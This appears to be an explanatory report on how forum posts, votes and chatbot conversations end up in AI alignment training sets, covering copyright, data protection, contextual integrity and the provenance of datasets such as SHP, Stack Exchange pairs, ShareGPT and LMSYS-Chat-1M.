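# Consent and provenance of the user-written text in AI alignment training sets

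## How people's writing ends up in alignment training sets

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but is a poor assistant, since it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it again on smaller, more carefully chosen collections, called alignment training sets, until it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. Paid writers produce some of the text in these sets, and other models produce much more. The rest comes from people who wrote it for other reasons, such as to get advice on a forum or help from a chatbot. Establishing what those people knew and agreed to, and who else claims the right to agree for them, depends on the text's provenance, which is the record of who wrote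 it, where it first appeared, and how and on what terms it reached a dataset.

### Tuning on instructions and preferences

Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this second phase of training, describes the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared. Developers began with an instruction dataset of roughly 10,000 prompts (the text a model responds to), each with an answer, usually written by a human, for the model to imitate. Next, people compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one, which produced a preference pair. Developers used pairs from roughly 100,000 prompts to train a separate reward model, which scores responses much as those people would. Finally, the main model answered another set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training shifted the main model towards answers that scored well.

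That last stage trains the model π to maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·D(π ‖ π_ref). Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Developers draw x from a dataset, but the model writes y itself, so a forum question can help shape a chatbot even if nobody copied a human answer to it.

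Training recipes have grown since then. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, mostly from other models, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 problems whose answers a program could check. The Manning edition of Lambert's book also describes methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. By 2026, leading models went through many rounds of such training.

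Every variant combines a prompt, a response and a judgement of which response is better. Different people can contribute each of these, so one contributor's consent does not show that the others consented. On a forum, one person asks, others reply and readers vote. In a chatbot, the user writes the prompt, the model responds, and the user may click a thumbs-up. In paid data work, Lambert notes that writing prompts and comparing responses are sometimes separate jobs, and that researchers still debate whether one person should do both, since people may reward answers that flatter the views in their own prompts.

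Cost has changed which of these contributions still come from people. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 to $10 or more per prompt, and that of a model's comparison at under a cent. Model-written responses have largely replaced human ones in instruction datasets. The change is less clear-cut for judgements, and leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People remain hard to replace as a source of prompts, because prompts determine which topics a model practises on. Models can write prompts too, often by elaborating on seed examples, so a "synthetic" question may still derive from one a person asked.

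### One post, from forum to chatbot

In an invented example, Ana writes to a family-advice forum under a pseudonym. Her sister stopped taking her medication after her baby was born, the sister's husband does not know, and Ana wonders whether to tell him. Forty people reply, and readers vote the replies up or down.

Ana chose to post, and she knows the page is public. When she joined the forum, she clicked to accept its user agreement, the contract for using the site. She is writing for other members, ideally ones who have been through something similar.

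Then somebody copies the forum. The site's owners might publish a data dump, a bulk copy of its posts, or an outsider might run a crawler over the pages. The owners can list what crawlers may fetch in a file called robots.txt, but the file cannot block them, and some crawlers ignore it, as *Position* (2025) points out. The owners and the collector therefore make the decision, and Ana hears nothing about it. If she deletes the post the next morning, any copy already made survives.

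A research team now turns the copy into preference pairs. Ana's post becomes the prompt, a popular reply and an unpopular one become the two responses, and the team uses the votes in place of a judgement about which response is better. The team also decides what to filter out, whether to remove names, and which licence to attach to the dataset. The licence sets terms for whoever uses the dataset next, but it is not evidence that Ana, the people who replied or the voters agreed to anything.

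After a dataset is released, other people may merge it into a larger collection and upload it again, perhaps under a different licence. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used collections for alignment training and found that repackaging often obscures the original source. Social media sites supplied text to about 16% of those datasets.

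Finally, a company downloads the bundle and trains a reward model on it. Its engineers choose the data mixture but may never read Ana's post, which has only a slight influence on the model's parameters. If Ana objected at this stage, it would be late, because training is expensive and, as Mahari and colleagues put it, largely irreversible. The reward model helps tune a chatbot, and a stranger later asks the chatbot about a relative who has stopped taking medication. Even if the person asking were Ana, nothing in the answer would tell her that she had contributed to it. Her sister, whom the post is about, has had no say at any point.

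### Four questions inside "was it allowed?"

The question of whether all this was allowed may be about copyright, the platform's user agreement, data protection law or research ethics. These rules come from different sources and protect different people.

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy and adapt what they write. Mahari and colleagues observe that users normally keep this right in their forum posts, though on some sites the platform holds it, as Amazon does for reviews. A dataset's makers can claim only what they added, such as annotations or an original selection, but most developers seem to assume that they own the whole dataset. Whether they needed Ana's permission depends partly on the country. American law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", and EU law has an exception for data mining that requires lawful access to the text. According to *Position*,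 a company that obtained the text unlawfully may infringe copyright even where the training itself counts as fair use. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) still calls the legal status of AI training unclear.

Mahari and colleagues expect US fair use doctrine to cover scraped posts more readily than text that annotators wrote specifically to train models, since training on the annotators' text uses it for its original purpose. If they are right, someone like Ana, who wrote to get advice and never imagined training, has a weaker copyright claim against it than an annotator does.

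The user agreement might forbid visitors from copying posts in bulk, or it might let the platform sell access to what Ana wrote. But it is a contract, so it may not bind people who never accepted it. OpenAI's terms, for example, bar customers from using its models' output to build competitors, but Mahari and colleagues note that a developer who finds such output in someone else's dataset may not have to obey terms they never accepted. Similarly, a company that downloads Ana's post as part of a bundle and has never visited the forum may owe the forum nothing under the agreement, though other legal claims could still apply.

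Data protection law, best known through the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, covers information about identifiable people regardless of who owns the words, so the sister matters at least as much as Ana. A pseudonym may not protect either of them if the post also mentions a town, a job and the week the baby arrived. How far this law applies to models is disputed. *Position* cites a 2025 European paper according to which a model counts as personal data if extracting information from it makes identifying someone reasonably likely.

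Research ethics covers what investigators owe the people they study, including obligations the law doesn't impose. A university team may have to satisfy an ethics board before using text from a forum, while a company building a product with the same text may have no such board.

A use can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the forum's members publish under terms that let anyone reuse their posts with credit, and a company credits Ana's username. Copyright and the user agreement allow this, but the dataset now contains her sister's medical history without the sister's knowledge, which is a problem under data protection law and for any ethics board. Suppose instead that a student asks Ana for her old post about bicycle gears, and she says yes. The use is ethical and the post reveals nothing private, but if the student collects it with a crawler that the forum's agreement prohibits,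 the student has broken a contract.

### Informed consent and contextual integrity

Informed consent is agreement to a particular use by someone who understands what the use involves and is free to refuse. Online, companies usually rely on a weaker form of consent. *Beyond Notice and Choice* describes the usual arrangement, in which a site presents its terms and the visitor accepts them by clicking "I agree" or just by continuing to use the site. A company may offer an opt-in, using the text only if the writer agrees first, or an opt-out, using it unless the writer objects.

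The privacy theorist Helen Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that better wording will not fix this. A notice that covers every recipient and use is too long for anyone to read, and a short one leaves out the details that would have changed people's minds. She calls this the transparency paradox. Most people accept that patients sign consent forms for surgery they barely understand, but Nissenbaum argues that those patients are really trusting the years of training, licensing boards, professional codes and peer oversight behind the form. People who click through a notice online have no comparable safeguards to rely on. Ana may also have posted before anyone trained chatbots on forum threads, in which case even an honest notice could not have described that use.

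Nissenbaum's alternative is contextual integrity, which she introduced to legal scholarship in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On this view, privacy means that information flows by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret or under their personal control. Patients expect a doctor to pass their records to a specialist but would be appalled if the doctor sold the records to a marketing firm. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition under which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle.

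She can use this to answer the claim that public text is fair game because it is public. When court files go online, their contents stay the same, but the recipients and the conditions of access change. The same is true of Ana's post. It still describes her sister's health and marriage, but Ana shared it with forum members in return for advice. A dataset's makers later send it to a company, and Ana gets nothing in return.

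Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* judges such a change by comparing the flow of information with the norms of its setting. If the flow conforms, the inquiry ends. If it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it yet, the next step is to weigh who gains and who loses, which moral and political principles are at stake, and whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting. Training on Ana's post could breach a norm, because members expect what they say about their families to stay among people trying to help. It could equally be a case without a norm, because forums had no settled custom about model training when she wrote. The weighing is also inconclusive, because a chatbot that gives frightened relatives sound advice arguably serves the forum's purpose, but members who learn where their stories went may stop sharing them.

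The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis criticizes that openness in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. He explains that, under the theory, an analyst judges a new practice by borrowing norms from an older setting that resembles it. Training on a forum could be compared to a newcomer reading old threads or to a marketing firm buying the membership list. The choice of comparison largely determines the result, and Diamantis expects that in court the better-funded side, usually the company, would repeatedly win the argument over which one to use. He objects to contextual integrity as a legal standard, but it still helps describe what changed between the forum and the dataset, including things that a yes-or-no question about consent misses, above all that the sister was never in a position to consent.

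### What companies keep to themselves

Outsiders can trace posts like Ana's only when somebody has published the dataset, and the leading companies mostly don't publish theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 items of public disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The researchers had rewritten many of the items since the previous year, which may explain part of the fall, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while the group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta averaged 36. Two of the items bear directly on consent. They cover which of its own products a company takes users' data from for training, and how it makes those users aware of this.

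Preference data is especially hard for outsiders to inspect. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because firms that sell human-made data often forbid buyers to release it. Outsiders also don't know what mix of human and machine judgements the latest models rely on. They can often establish that a particular forum thread is in an open dataset, and sometimes that a named open model was trained on it. For ChatGPT or Claude, they have to rely on company policies, information disclosed in court, and guesswork.

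## What dataset papers record about text taken from forums

Researchers who build training sets from forum posts usually write their papers for other engineers, so they give exact filters and vote thresholds that others could reuse. They seldom discuss the people who wrote the posts. The main datasets date from 2019 to 2023, and researchers still train on several of them.

### Reddit posts as summarising exercises

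Reddit is divided into thousands of topic forums, called subreddits. People who write long posts there often add a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In 2017, researchers led by Michael Völske published a collection of about 3 million such posts. OpenAI used it in one of the experiments that established the method of training a reward model and then using it to train a language model further. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which aimed to produce a model whose summaries would tell readers what was in a post without their having to open it.

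"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes a dataset of Reddit posts from 29 subreddits, chosen because a general reader could understand them. Filtering removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, posts too long for the model, follow-ups to earlier posts, and posts that software flagged for subjects such as graphic sex or suicide. This left 287,790 posts, of which 123,169 also had a usable summary by the writer, mostly meaning one that was neither too short nor too long.

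Because of the whitelist, most of the training posts were about relationships. r/relationships alone supplied 63,324 posts, or 54% of the total, and r/relationship_advice, r/dating_advice and r/BreakUps bring the share to about two thirds. Smaller numbers came from r/legaladvice, r/offmychest and r/AskDocs, where people ask medical questions. The team's concern about this concentration was that a model trained on relationship trouble might summarise other things badly, and the model's good results on news articles largely reassured them. If Ana had posted her question about her sister on r/relationships with a TL;DR at the end, it could have passed every filter.

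Reddit users wrote the posts and the original summaries. Contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, made 64,832 comparisons between summaries of the posts. OpenAI trained a reward model on those comparisons. The summarising model then summarised posts about a million times in training, with each post used as a prompt three or four times on average. This stage did not require the users' own summaries. Readers preferred the summaries of even the smaller of the two main models to the users' own 61% of the time.

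Stiennon and colleagues describe their contractors in some detail. OpenAI paid them by the hour, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, and the paper thanks 36 of them by name for data it calls essential. It doesn't thank the Reddit users who wrote the posts, though it reprints one post in full, in which a 20-year-old asks for tips the day before a first date and explains how he met the woman. The researchers warn that user-submitted posts often contain offensive or biased material, which a model may learn, and they recommend involving people from affected groups in deciding what good behaviour is. Their statement on broader impacts doesn't consider whether the posters would have agreed to having their posts used or reprinted. The text given to the model included the subreddit, title and post, but not the username.

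### Anthropic's eight million pairs

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train a reward model on the unpaid comparisons that forum users make. The team at Anthropic added a stage called preference model pre-training between general training and training on paid comparisons. In this stage, the reward model learned from millions of public judgements on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Reddit later cited the paper in its lawsuit against Anthropic.

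Appendix C.1 describes the data. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites of which the programming site Stack Overflow is the best known, supplied 5.8 million training pairs. The team took them from a data dump. For each question they gave every answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted the answer

An answer with negative votes got a score of −1. The team then picked two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one better.

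| Upvotes | Accepted by the asker? | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | yes | log₂ 8 + 1 | 4 |
| 15 | no | log₂ 16 | 4 |
| 3 | no | log₂ 4 | 2 |
| 0 | yes | log₂ 1 + 1 | 1 |

The accepted answer with 7 upvotes therefore scores higher than the unaccepted one with 3. It ties with an unaccepted answer that has 15, so those two cannot form a pair. Because the score is logarithmic, an answer needs roughly twice the votes to gain a point, and acceptance by the asker adds as much as that doubling. Small differences in votes usually don't change the score. For example, answers with 100 and 110 upvotes both score 7.

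For Reddit, the team used Pushshift, a third-party archive that republished the site's posts and comments in bulk until Reddit cut off its access in 2023. They paired comment threads under the same post that were identical except for the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as better. This produced 1.1 million training pairs. The appendix gives the archive's web address but describes no arrangement with Reddit or the commenters.

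The Reddit pairs came from 50 subreddits that the team believed had the best data (the printed list has 51 entries, but r/UpliftingNews appears twice). Many are about hobbies or general knowledge, such as r/boardgames, r/gardening and r/AskHistorians. In others, including r/relationship_advice, r/socialskills, r/personalfinance and r/SkincareAddiction, people describe their own lives. The team left out r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, to avoid training on a subreddit whose posts appeared in one of their tests.

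They also removed comments from bots and comments that were already deleted, though presumably not ones that people deleted after Pushshift had copied them. It is less clear what they did with usernames. The format in the appendix has a "username" slot beside every post and comment, and Askell and colleagues write that they replaced each one with the author's "alias". This probably means that they filled the slot with the person's Reddit name, so that the text showed who was speaking. They may instead have used invented names, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who uses one pseudonym across several forums.

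Wikipedia pages don't receive votes, so the team looked for edits that undid "suspected vandalism" and paired the damaged section of each page with the repaired one. This gave 1.4 million training pairs. The team was in effect using each editor's repair as a judgment of writing quality, with the vandal's text as the example of bad writing.

The reward model gives each text in a pair a number, r, and training reduces the loss log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). This loss is about 0.69 if both texts get the same number, 0.13 if the better text is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. The team also trained the model to predict the better example word by word, including the question, so the model was trained to imitate popular answers as well as rank them.

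One side experiment replaced the lower-voted comment in each Reddit pair with text from a language model. The resulting reward model did better on two later tests, one of them by a wide margin, so the lower-voted comments were already replaceable in 2021.

Elsewhere in the same paper, the team took questions and answers from Stack Exchange and put a label before each answer marking it as the assistant's words, to keep the text close to the format of a conversation with an assistant. As a result, a user's advice appears in the data as something an AI said.

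The general benefit of the forum data was largest where paid data was scarce. Models with more than about a billion parameters improved significantly if they were trained on the forum data before learning from only 500 comparisons. Neither the appendix nor the discussion of broader impacts mentions the writers' consent. Askell and colleagues observe that the choice of who provides feedback has broad implications, but they do not apply this to the millions of forum users whose feedback they used.

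### Stanford's account of its right to the text

Anthropic did not release its Reddit pairs. In early 2023, Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford released Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public set of 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. They chose large forums where people ask questions and readers value a reply for being helpful. Engineering questions supplied the most pairs, 62,888. Another 23,287 came from r/legaladvice and 7,219 from r/askdocs.

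The group saw a flaw in using raw votes. A comment that appears early gets seen by more people, so it collects more votes whether or not it is any good. They therefore counted a preference only when a later comment had overtaken an earlier one. Suppose one reply appears at nine o'clock and ends up with 40 points, and a second appears at noon and ends up with 60. The noon reply must have won on something other than its head start, so the two form a pair. If the nine o'clock reply had the 60 points, the group would discard the comparison. (The formal rule on the dataset's documentation page, or card, has the order of the comments the wrong way round, though the explanation and the data fields make the intention plain.)

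The Stanford group included only posts with at least 10 points and comments with at least 2. It left out adult content, posts their writers had edited, and anything by moderators or by people whose accounts no longer existed. Reddit made it hard to retrieve more than the top 1,000 posts of a subreddit, so the group used the site's search to find similar posts, up to about 7,500 per subreddit.

The released files have no username field, but they include Reddit's identifier for every post and comment, which anyone can use to find the original page and any username on it. The dataset's makers could also use these identifiers to check which posts have since disappeared from Reddit and remove them from the dataset. The card lists a contact for questions but doesn't describe a procedure for doing this.

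The SHP dataset card is the only one of these documents that discusses who owns the text. According to the card, the Stanford group scraped Reddit in line with its terms for programmers, "without any direct communication or written agreements with Reddit". Under those terms, as the card summarises them, users own what they post, and Reddit gives programmers a licence to copy and display it. Reddit can revoke the licence, and programmers cannot transfer or sublicense it. By that description, Stanford could not pass its licence on to people who download SHP. The users could have given permission, but the card does not record that anyone asked them.

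The group cites precedent instead. Facebook's researchers had released a Reddit dataset without a licence, Pushshift had released all of Reddit without one as far as the group knew, and Anthropic had also used Reddit for preference data. These examples show that the practice was common, but not that the writers allowed it. The group encourages others to build reward models and, on the same page, disclaims responsibility for what they do with the data.

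### Stack Exchange and the reuse licence

People who post on Stack Exchange agree in advance to a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse their writing, provided they credit the writer and share adaptations on the same terms. According to a re-uploaded copy of the *Stack Exchange data dump*, version 2.5 of the licence covers posts from before April 2011, version 3.0 covers posts from then until May 2018, and version 4.0 covers posts since. It is still unclear what would count as credit when the posts are used to train a reward model.

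The best-known preference set from these sites has been repackaged several times. Lambert and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released it in 2023 as a collection of Stack Exchange questions, each with several answers and a preference score. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists it at 10.8 million examples. The survey wrongly attributes the set to Anthropic's 2021 paper, probably because it follows Anthropic's method, and describes it as coming from Stack Overflow, though it also covers other Stack Exchange sites.

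A repackaged version, *StackExchange Paired*, then arranged the scored answers in pairs, with no more than ten pairs per question, and shuffled them. PyTorch's *stack_exchange_paired_dataset*, a function in a popular training library, fetches this version by default. A developer can now train on the pairs by typing one line of code, without visiting Stack Exchange or the page where Hugging Face documented the set.

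The answers also serve as an instruction dataset. In a guide to tuning Meta's Llama model, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends training the model first on the text of the answers, which provide "over 10 million instructions", and then on the preferences between them. Someone who wrote a good answer in 2012 may therefore have supplied both an example for the first stage and a preferred response for the second.

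### Questions and quarrels

On the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, people ask for simple explanations of difficult things. In 2019, Facebook's AI researchers turned it into a dataset, ELI5, which Stanford lists at 270,000 examples with comments and scores. In 2021, OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that searched the web before answering, and took most of its training questions from ELI5, without the Reddit answers. Paid contractors demonstrated how to search and judged the model's answers. The Reddit users had posted their questions simply to learn something.

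OpenAI published the contractors' comparisons, and others trained models on them. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) notes that OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, used them for its reward model. By then a Reddit user's question had passed through Facebook, OpenAI and OpenAssistant. Such questions usually reveal little about the people who asked them, so few of them may mind losing control of what they wrote.

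On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a dispute, usually with a partner, relative or friend, and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The replies are moral verdicts, which made the forum convenient for researchers who wanted to teach or test moral judgement. *Scruples*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, contains 32,000 of these anecdotes with 625,000 judgements by commenters. *Social Chemistry 101*, by some of the same researchers, contains rules of thumb that paid workers wrote about roughly 104,000 situations taken from the forum, a subreddit for confessions, an advice column and a collection of short stories. *ETHICS*, by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, combines five datasets, one of which covers whether actions are morally acceptable and includes posts from r/AmItheAsshole.

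Many researchers use these sets only to test models. Askell and colleagues also tuned their reward models on the training portion of ETHICS, so the dataset counts as an alignment training set in this report.

Of all the forum writers in these datasets, people who posted on r/AmItheAsshole came closest to asking for what the researchers collected, because they asked strangers for a verdict and the dataset stores one. But they wanted a verdict on a specific dispute with someone they knew, such as a mother-in-law. That person is also in the data, as the poster described them, along with a verdict reached without their side of the story.

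### Voters as unpaid labellers

In most of these sets, the preference labels come from the votes of people who wrote none of the text, whereas OpenAI paid contractors to do the labeling. A Reddit user may upvote a reply because it is funny, because they agree with it, or because it is useful and they want to move it up the page. When a dataset's makers turn the vote totals into preference pairs, they use these voters as annotators for a task the voters have never heard of.

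*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that commissioning one human comparison costs about $1.30 in wages. At that price, replacing SHP would cost about $500,000, and replacing the largest forum set with published details, which has 15 million pairs, would cost nearly $20 million. These rough figures probably overstate the value of the votes, because the same answer, with the same votes, appears in many pairs.

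Dataset makers also decide what the votes mean, and their rules differ. If two answers have 3 and 4 upvotes, Anthropic's formula gives both a score of 2, which indicates no preference. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, which drew on 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, selected pairs in which the higher-voted answer had 30% more upvotes than the other, so this pair would pass. Stanford's rule would depend on which answer had appeared first. None of the voters stated a preference between the two answers, and many will have read only one of them.

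Voters also influence one another when a site displays its scores. Stanford cites a 2013 experiment in which a high score made further positive votes more likely, and warns that a public tally may differ from how the same people would vote without seeing it.

Banerjee and colleagues tested how well such labels work for training a chatbot. They trained three open models on SHP and on other sources, and had another model judge the answers. Training on SHP eventually made all three models worse than they had been without it. With HelpSteer3, for which annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines, results improved steadily as the amount of data grew. The researchers suspect that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and local custom as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments don't sound like an assistant. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not close the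 gap. Because the test favoured sets that resemble chatbot conversations and the voters were judging something else, the results don't show that the voters had poor judgement.

Some researchers see an advantage in forum voters not knowing that their votes will train a model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, argue that a model will understand human preferences only when it learns from people's natural choices instead of conscious labelling. This has some merit, since annotators who know they are training a model may reward whatever they think the instructions call for. But voters cannot give informed consent without knowing the purpose, and if they knew it, they would no longer be making the natural choices the researchers want.

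SHP records vote totals but not who voted, so no one could easily ask the voters for consent later. A voter who regretted helping to train a reward model would have no individual record to withdraw.

### What the writers expected

Völske's team published the TL;DR set in 2017, a year before OpenAI's first GPT model, so nobody whose post is in it can have written with such a model in mind. Every post in SHP dates from before 2023, and ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so nearly all these writers posted too early for anyone to have asked them about chatbots.

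Forum users might have agreed to the use of their posts as training data if they had been asked. An engineer who spent evenings answering strangers' questions under a reuse licence might be pleased to help a few million more people, or might resent a company selling the result. Someone who asked r/AskDocs about a rash might not mind, provided nobody could connect the rash with a name. The dataset papers don't show what the writers would have wanted, because the researchers studied text and scores and did not contact them. The papers also don't report how many of the writers were teenagers, how many thought of their subreddit as a fairly small group, or how many later tried to take a post down.

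The filters are also poor evidence of expectations, because respect and convenience can lead to the same dataset. A team that leaves out deleted comments or posts about suicide may be protecting people, avoiding unpleasant outputs or cleaning the data. When teams give a reason, it usually concerns the model. OpenAI wanted posts a general reader could follow, Anthropic wanted to keep its test uncontaminated, and Stanford wanted votes that measured helpfulness.

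### Old posts in new models

Researchers still train models on the posts in these older datasets. The TL;DR comparisons are now a standard test for new training methods. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (January 2025) and *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (December 2025) both used them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used SHP as training data, and *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (September 2026) used both SHP's explainlikeimfive posts and the Hugging Face set. SHP also has a larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, which has between 1 and 10 million rows from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

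Most of this is academic work on small models and reveals little about commercial products, but *WorldPM* is the exception. To extend Anthropic's 2021 experiment, Wang and colleagues first collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question site Quora. For each post, they drew two responses at random and labelled the one with more net upvotes as preferred. The reward model trained on Stack Exchange scored highest on RewardBench, a common test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, with 84.4% against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on pairs from the mathematics site alone gave 83.3%, although most of the test was unrelated to mathematics.

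The team then gathered every Stack Exchange post and vote it could, which came to the 15 million pairs, and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on them. The larger models became much better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers but did not improve steadily on questions of taste. Alibaba's team used the result in its internal training process, so votes that people had cast to sort answers on a help site helped tune a leading developer's models. Scores on most of the company's own tests rose by between 4% and 8%. The team names other forums and social media as untapped sources of more data.

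SHP has no licence, so later users have had to decide how to handle it. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues listed the licence of every source they used. They reported that SHP has no formal licence, repeated Stanford's statement that the original Reddit users own the content, and added that their own research was non-commercial and consistent with these terms.

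## What dataset papers record about text typed into chatbots

Chat logs, the stored conversations between people and chatbots, resemble an assistant's future work more closely than forum posts do, because they contain prompts as people type them, each followed by a model's response. They also tend to be more private, since people typing into a chatbot see nobody else there, while forum users know that strangers will read their posts. What the organisations collecting these logs told users ranged from nothing about training to a full research consent form.

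### Customer prompts behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in early 2022, was the immediate predecessor of ChatGPT. Many of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from OpenAI customers trying out earlier versions of the model on a test page called the Playground. According to OpenAI's paper on the model, the Playground showed customers a notice whenever they used an InstructGPT model, warning that their data could be used to train further models.

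OpenAI relied on these customers more heavily as training went on:

| Stage of training | Prompts from customers | Prompts written by contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating written answers | 1,430 | 11,295 |
| Training the reward model | 26,584 | 6,623 |
| Tuning against the reward model | 31,144 | 0 |

Contractors wrote most of the first batch of prompts for training InstructGPT because the original GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, so few customers gave it any. Once a rough version of InstructGPT was on OpenAI's Playground, customers supplied realistic requests without being paid.

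OpenAI used at most 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It left out data from customers who had built the model into their own products, so people using those products did not contribute prompts without knowing it. About 40 contractors wrote answers and ranked the model's responses, so they read some of what customers had typed. The paper doesn't say whether the notice to customers mentioned these contractors. It also doesn't mention paying customers for their prompts or giving them a way to withdraw one. OpenAI never published the prompts, so customers cannot check whether theirs are included.

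The notice was fairly good because it named training as a purpose and customers saw it when they were about to type. Many of them were developers, who would have known what training a model meant. OpenAI had admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and its researchers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone language models might affect.

### Links that people meant for their friends

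Users of ShareGPT received less warning. Dom Eccleston, a British developer, released this browser extension in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT did not yet have its own sharing button. One click turned a conversation into a web page with a permanent link. The extension's Chrome Web Store listing, *ShareGPT*, shows 40,000 users and invites them to share links "with your friends". The site also had a page where anyone could browse examples, so an attentive user could have worked out that strangers might read a shared conversation. The listing did not suggest that shared conversations might be used to train a chatbot.

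ShareGPT let programmers request lists of conversations, sorted by date or number of views, 50 at a time, so 1,400 requests would list 70,000 conversations. A team from Berkeley and other universities, later known as LMSYS, collected about that many in early 2023 to train an open chatbot called Vicuna. *Vicuna*, LMSYS's announcement of the model, describes converting the pages to plain text and filtering them for quality. It also compares Vicuna's costs with those of Alpaca, a similar chatbot from Stanford. Alpaca's developers spent $500 on having an OpenAI model write their data. The entry for Vicuna lists only the cost of training, and ShareGPT's users received only a convenient link for the data they had supplied.

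According to the European Open Source AI Index, a later version of Vicuna used around 140,000 ShareGPT conversations, which its developers refused to release. The refusal did little for the people who had written them, because others had made their own copies. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes one collection that grew from about 52,000 conversations to 90,000. In 2023, responding to an allegation that Google had trained its chatbot Bard on ShareGPT conversations, a Google spokesperson quoted by Android Authority said that Bard used no data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT.

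Accounts of how public access to ShareGPT ended differ slightly. The card on Hugging Face says only that someone scraped the conversations before the API "was shut down". A copy of ShareGPT's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, says that the function for listing conversations was disabled "due to excess traffic". A later copy there says that nobody had actively maintained the project as of 2024 and that API access had ended altogether. Most likely, the developers first switched off the listing function because of the load and later abandoned the rest. Scrapers may well have caused much of the traffic, since they needed that function. But the developers' stated reason was traffic, so the closure isn't evidence that they were trying to protect their users.

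The same misunderstanding came up in 2025, after conversations shared through ChatGPT's own sharing feature appeared in Google searches. Users had chosen in a pop-up window to make those chats shareable, and OpenAI at first called its labelling "sufficiently clear". Fortune (2025) reported concern that some users had only wanted to send a chat to friends or relatives. OpenAI then withdrew the option that let search engines find the chats.

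Collectors still gather shared links. Hugging Face's *sharetrawl* held 244,484 conversations from nine platforms in September 2026, and its maintainers update it every week. Anyone who downloads it must delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed, a protection ShareGPT's users did not have. Deletion still depends on the writer taking the chat down, the maintainers noticing and every recipient complying.

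### A vote between two anonymous models

LMSYS then collected conversations directly through a free website, which it ran from April 2023, where people could talk to many different models. In its best-known part, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for one or neither before seeing their names. The same person therefore supplies both the prompt and the judgement in a preference pair. Because the site's purpose is obvious, the vote is a deliberate judgement about AI, unlike an upvote on Reddit.

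Visitors did not need an account, but they had to accept terms of use before chatting. The terms described the site as a research preview and allowed it to collect their dialogue and distribute it under a Creative Commons licence. The site later added a request not to upload anything private. The terms covered publication and, by implication, almost any later use, though someone eager to try a new model might have skimmed them. In return for their data, visitors could use models for free, including some they would otherwise have had to pay for.

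The main release, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. Its makers used a subset as an instruction dataset to tune Meta's Llama 2 to roughly the level of Vicuna. In a smaller release, LMSYS (2023) published 33,000 Arena conversations with the users' votes, a form of preference data that users had provided for free. It noted that Meta had spent an estimated $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 and kept it private.

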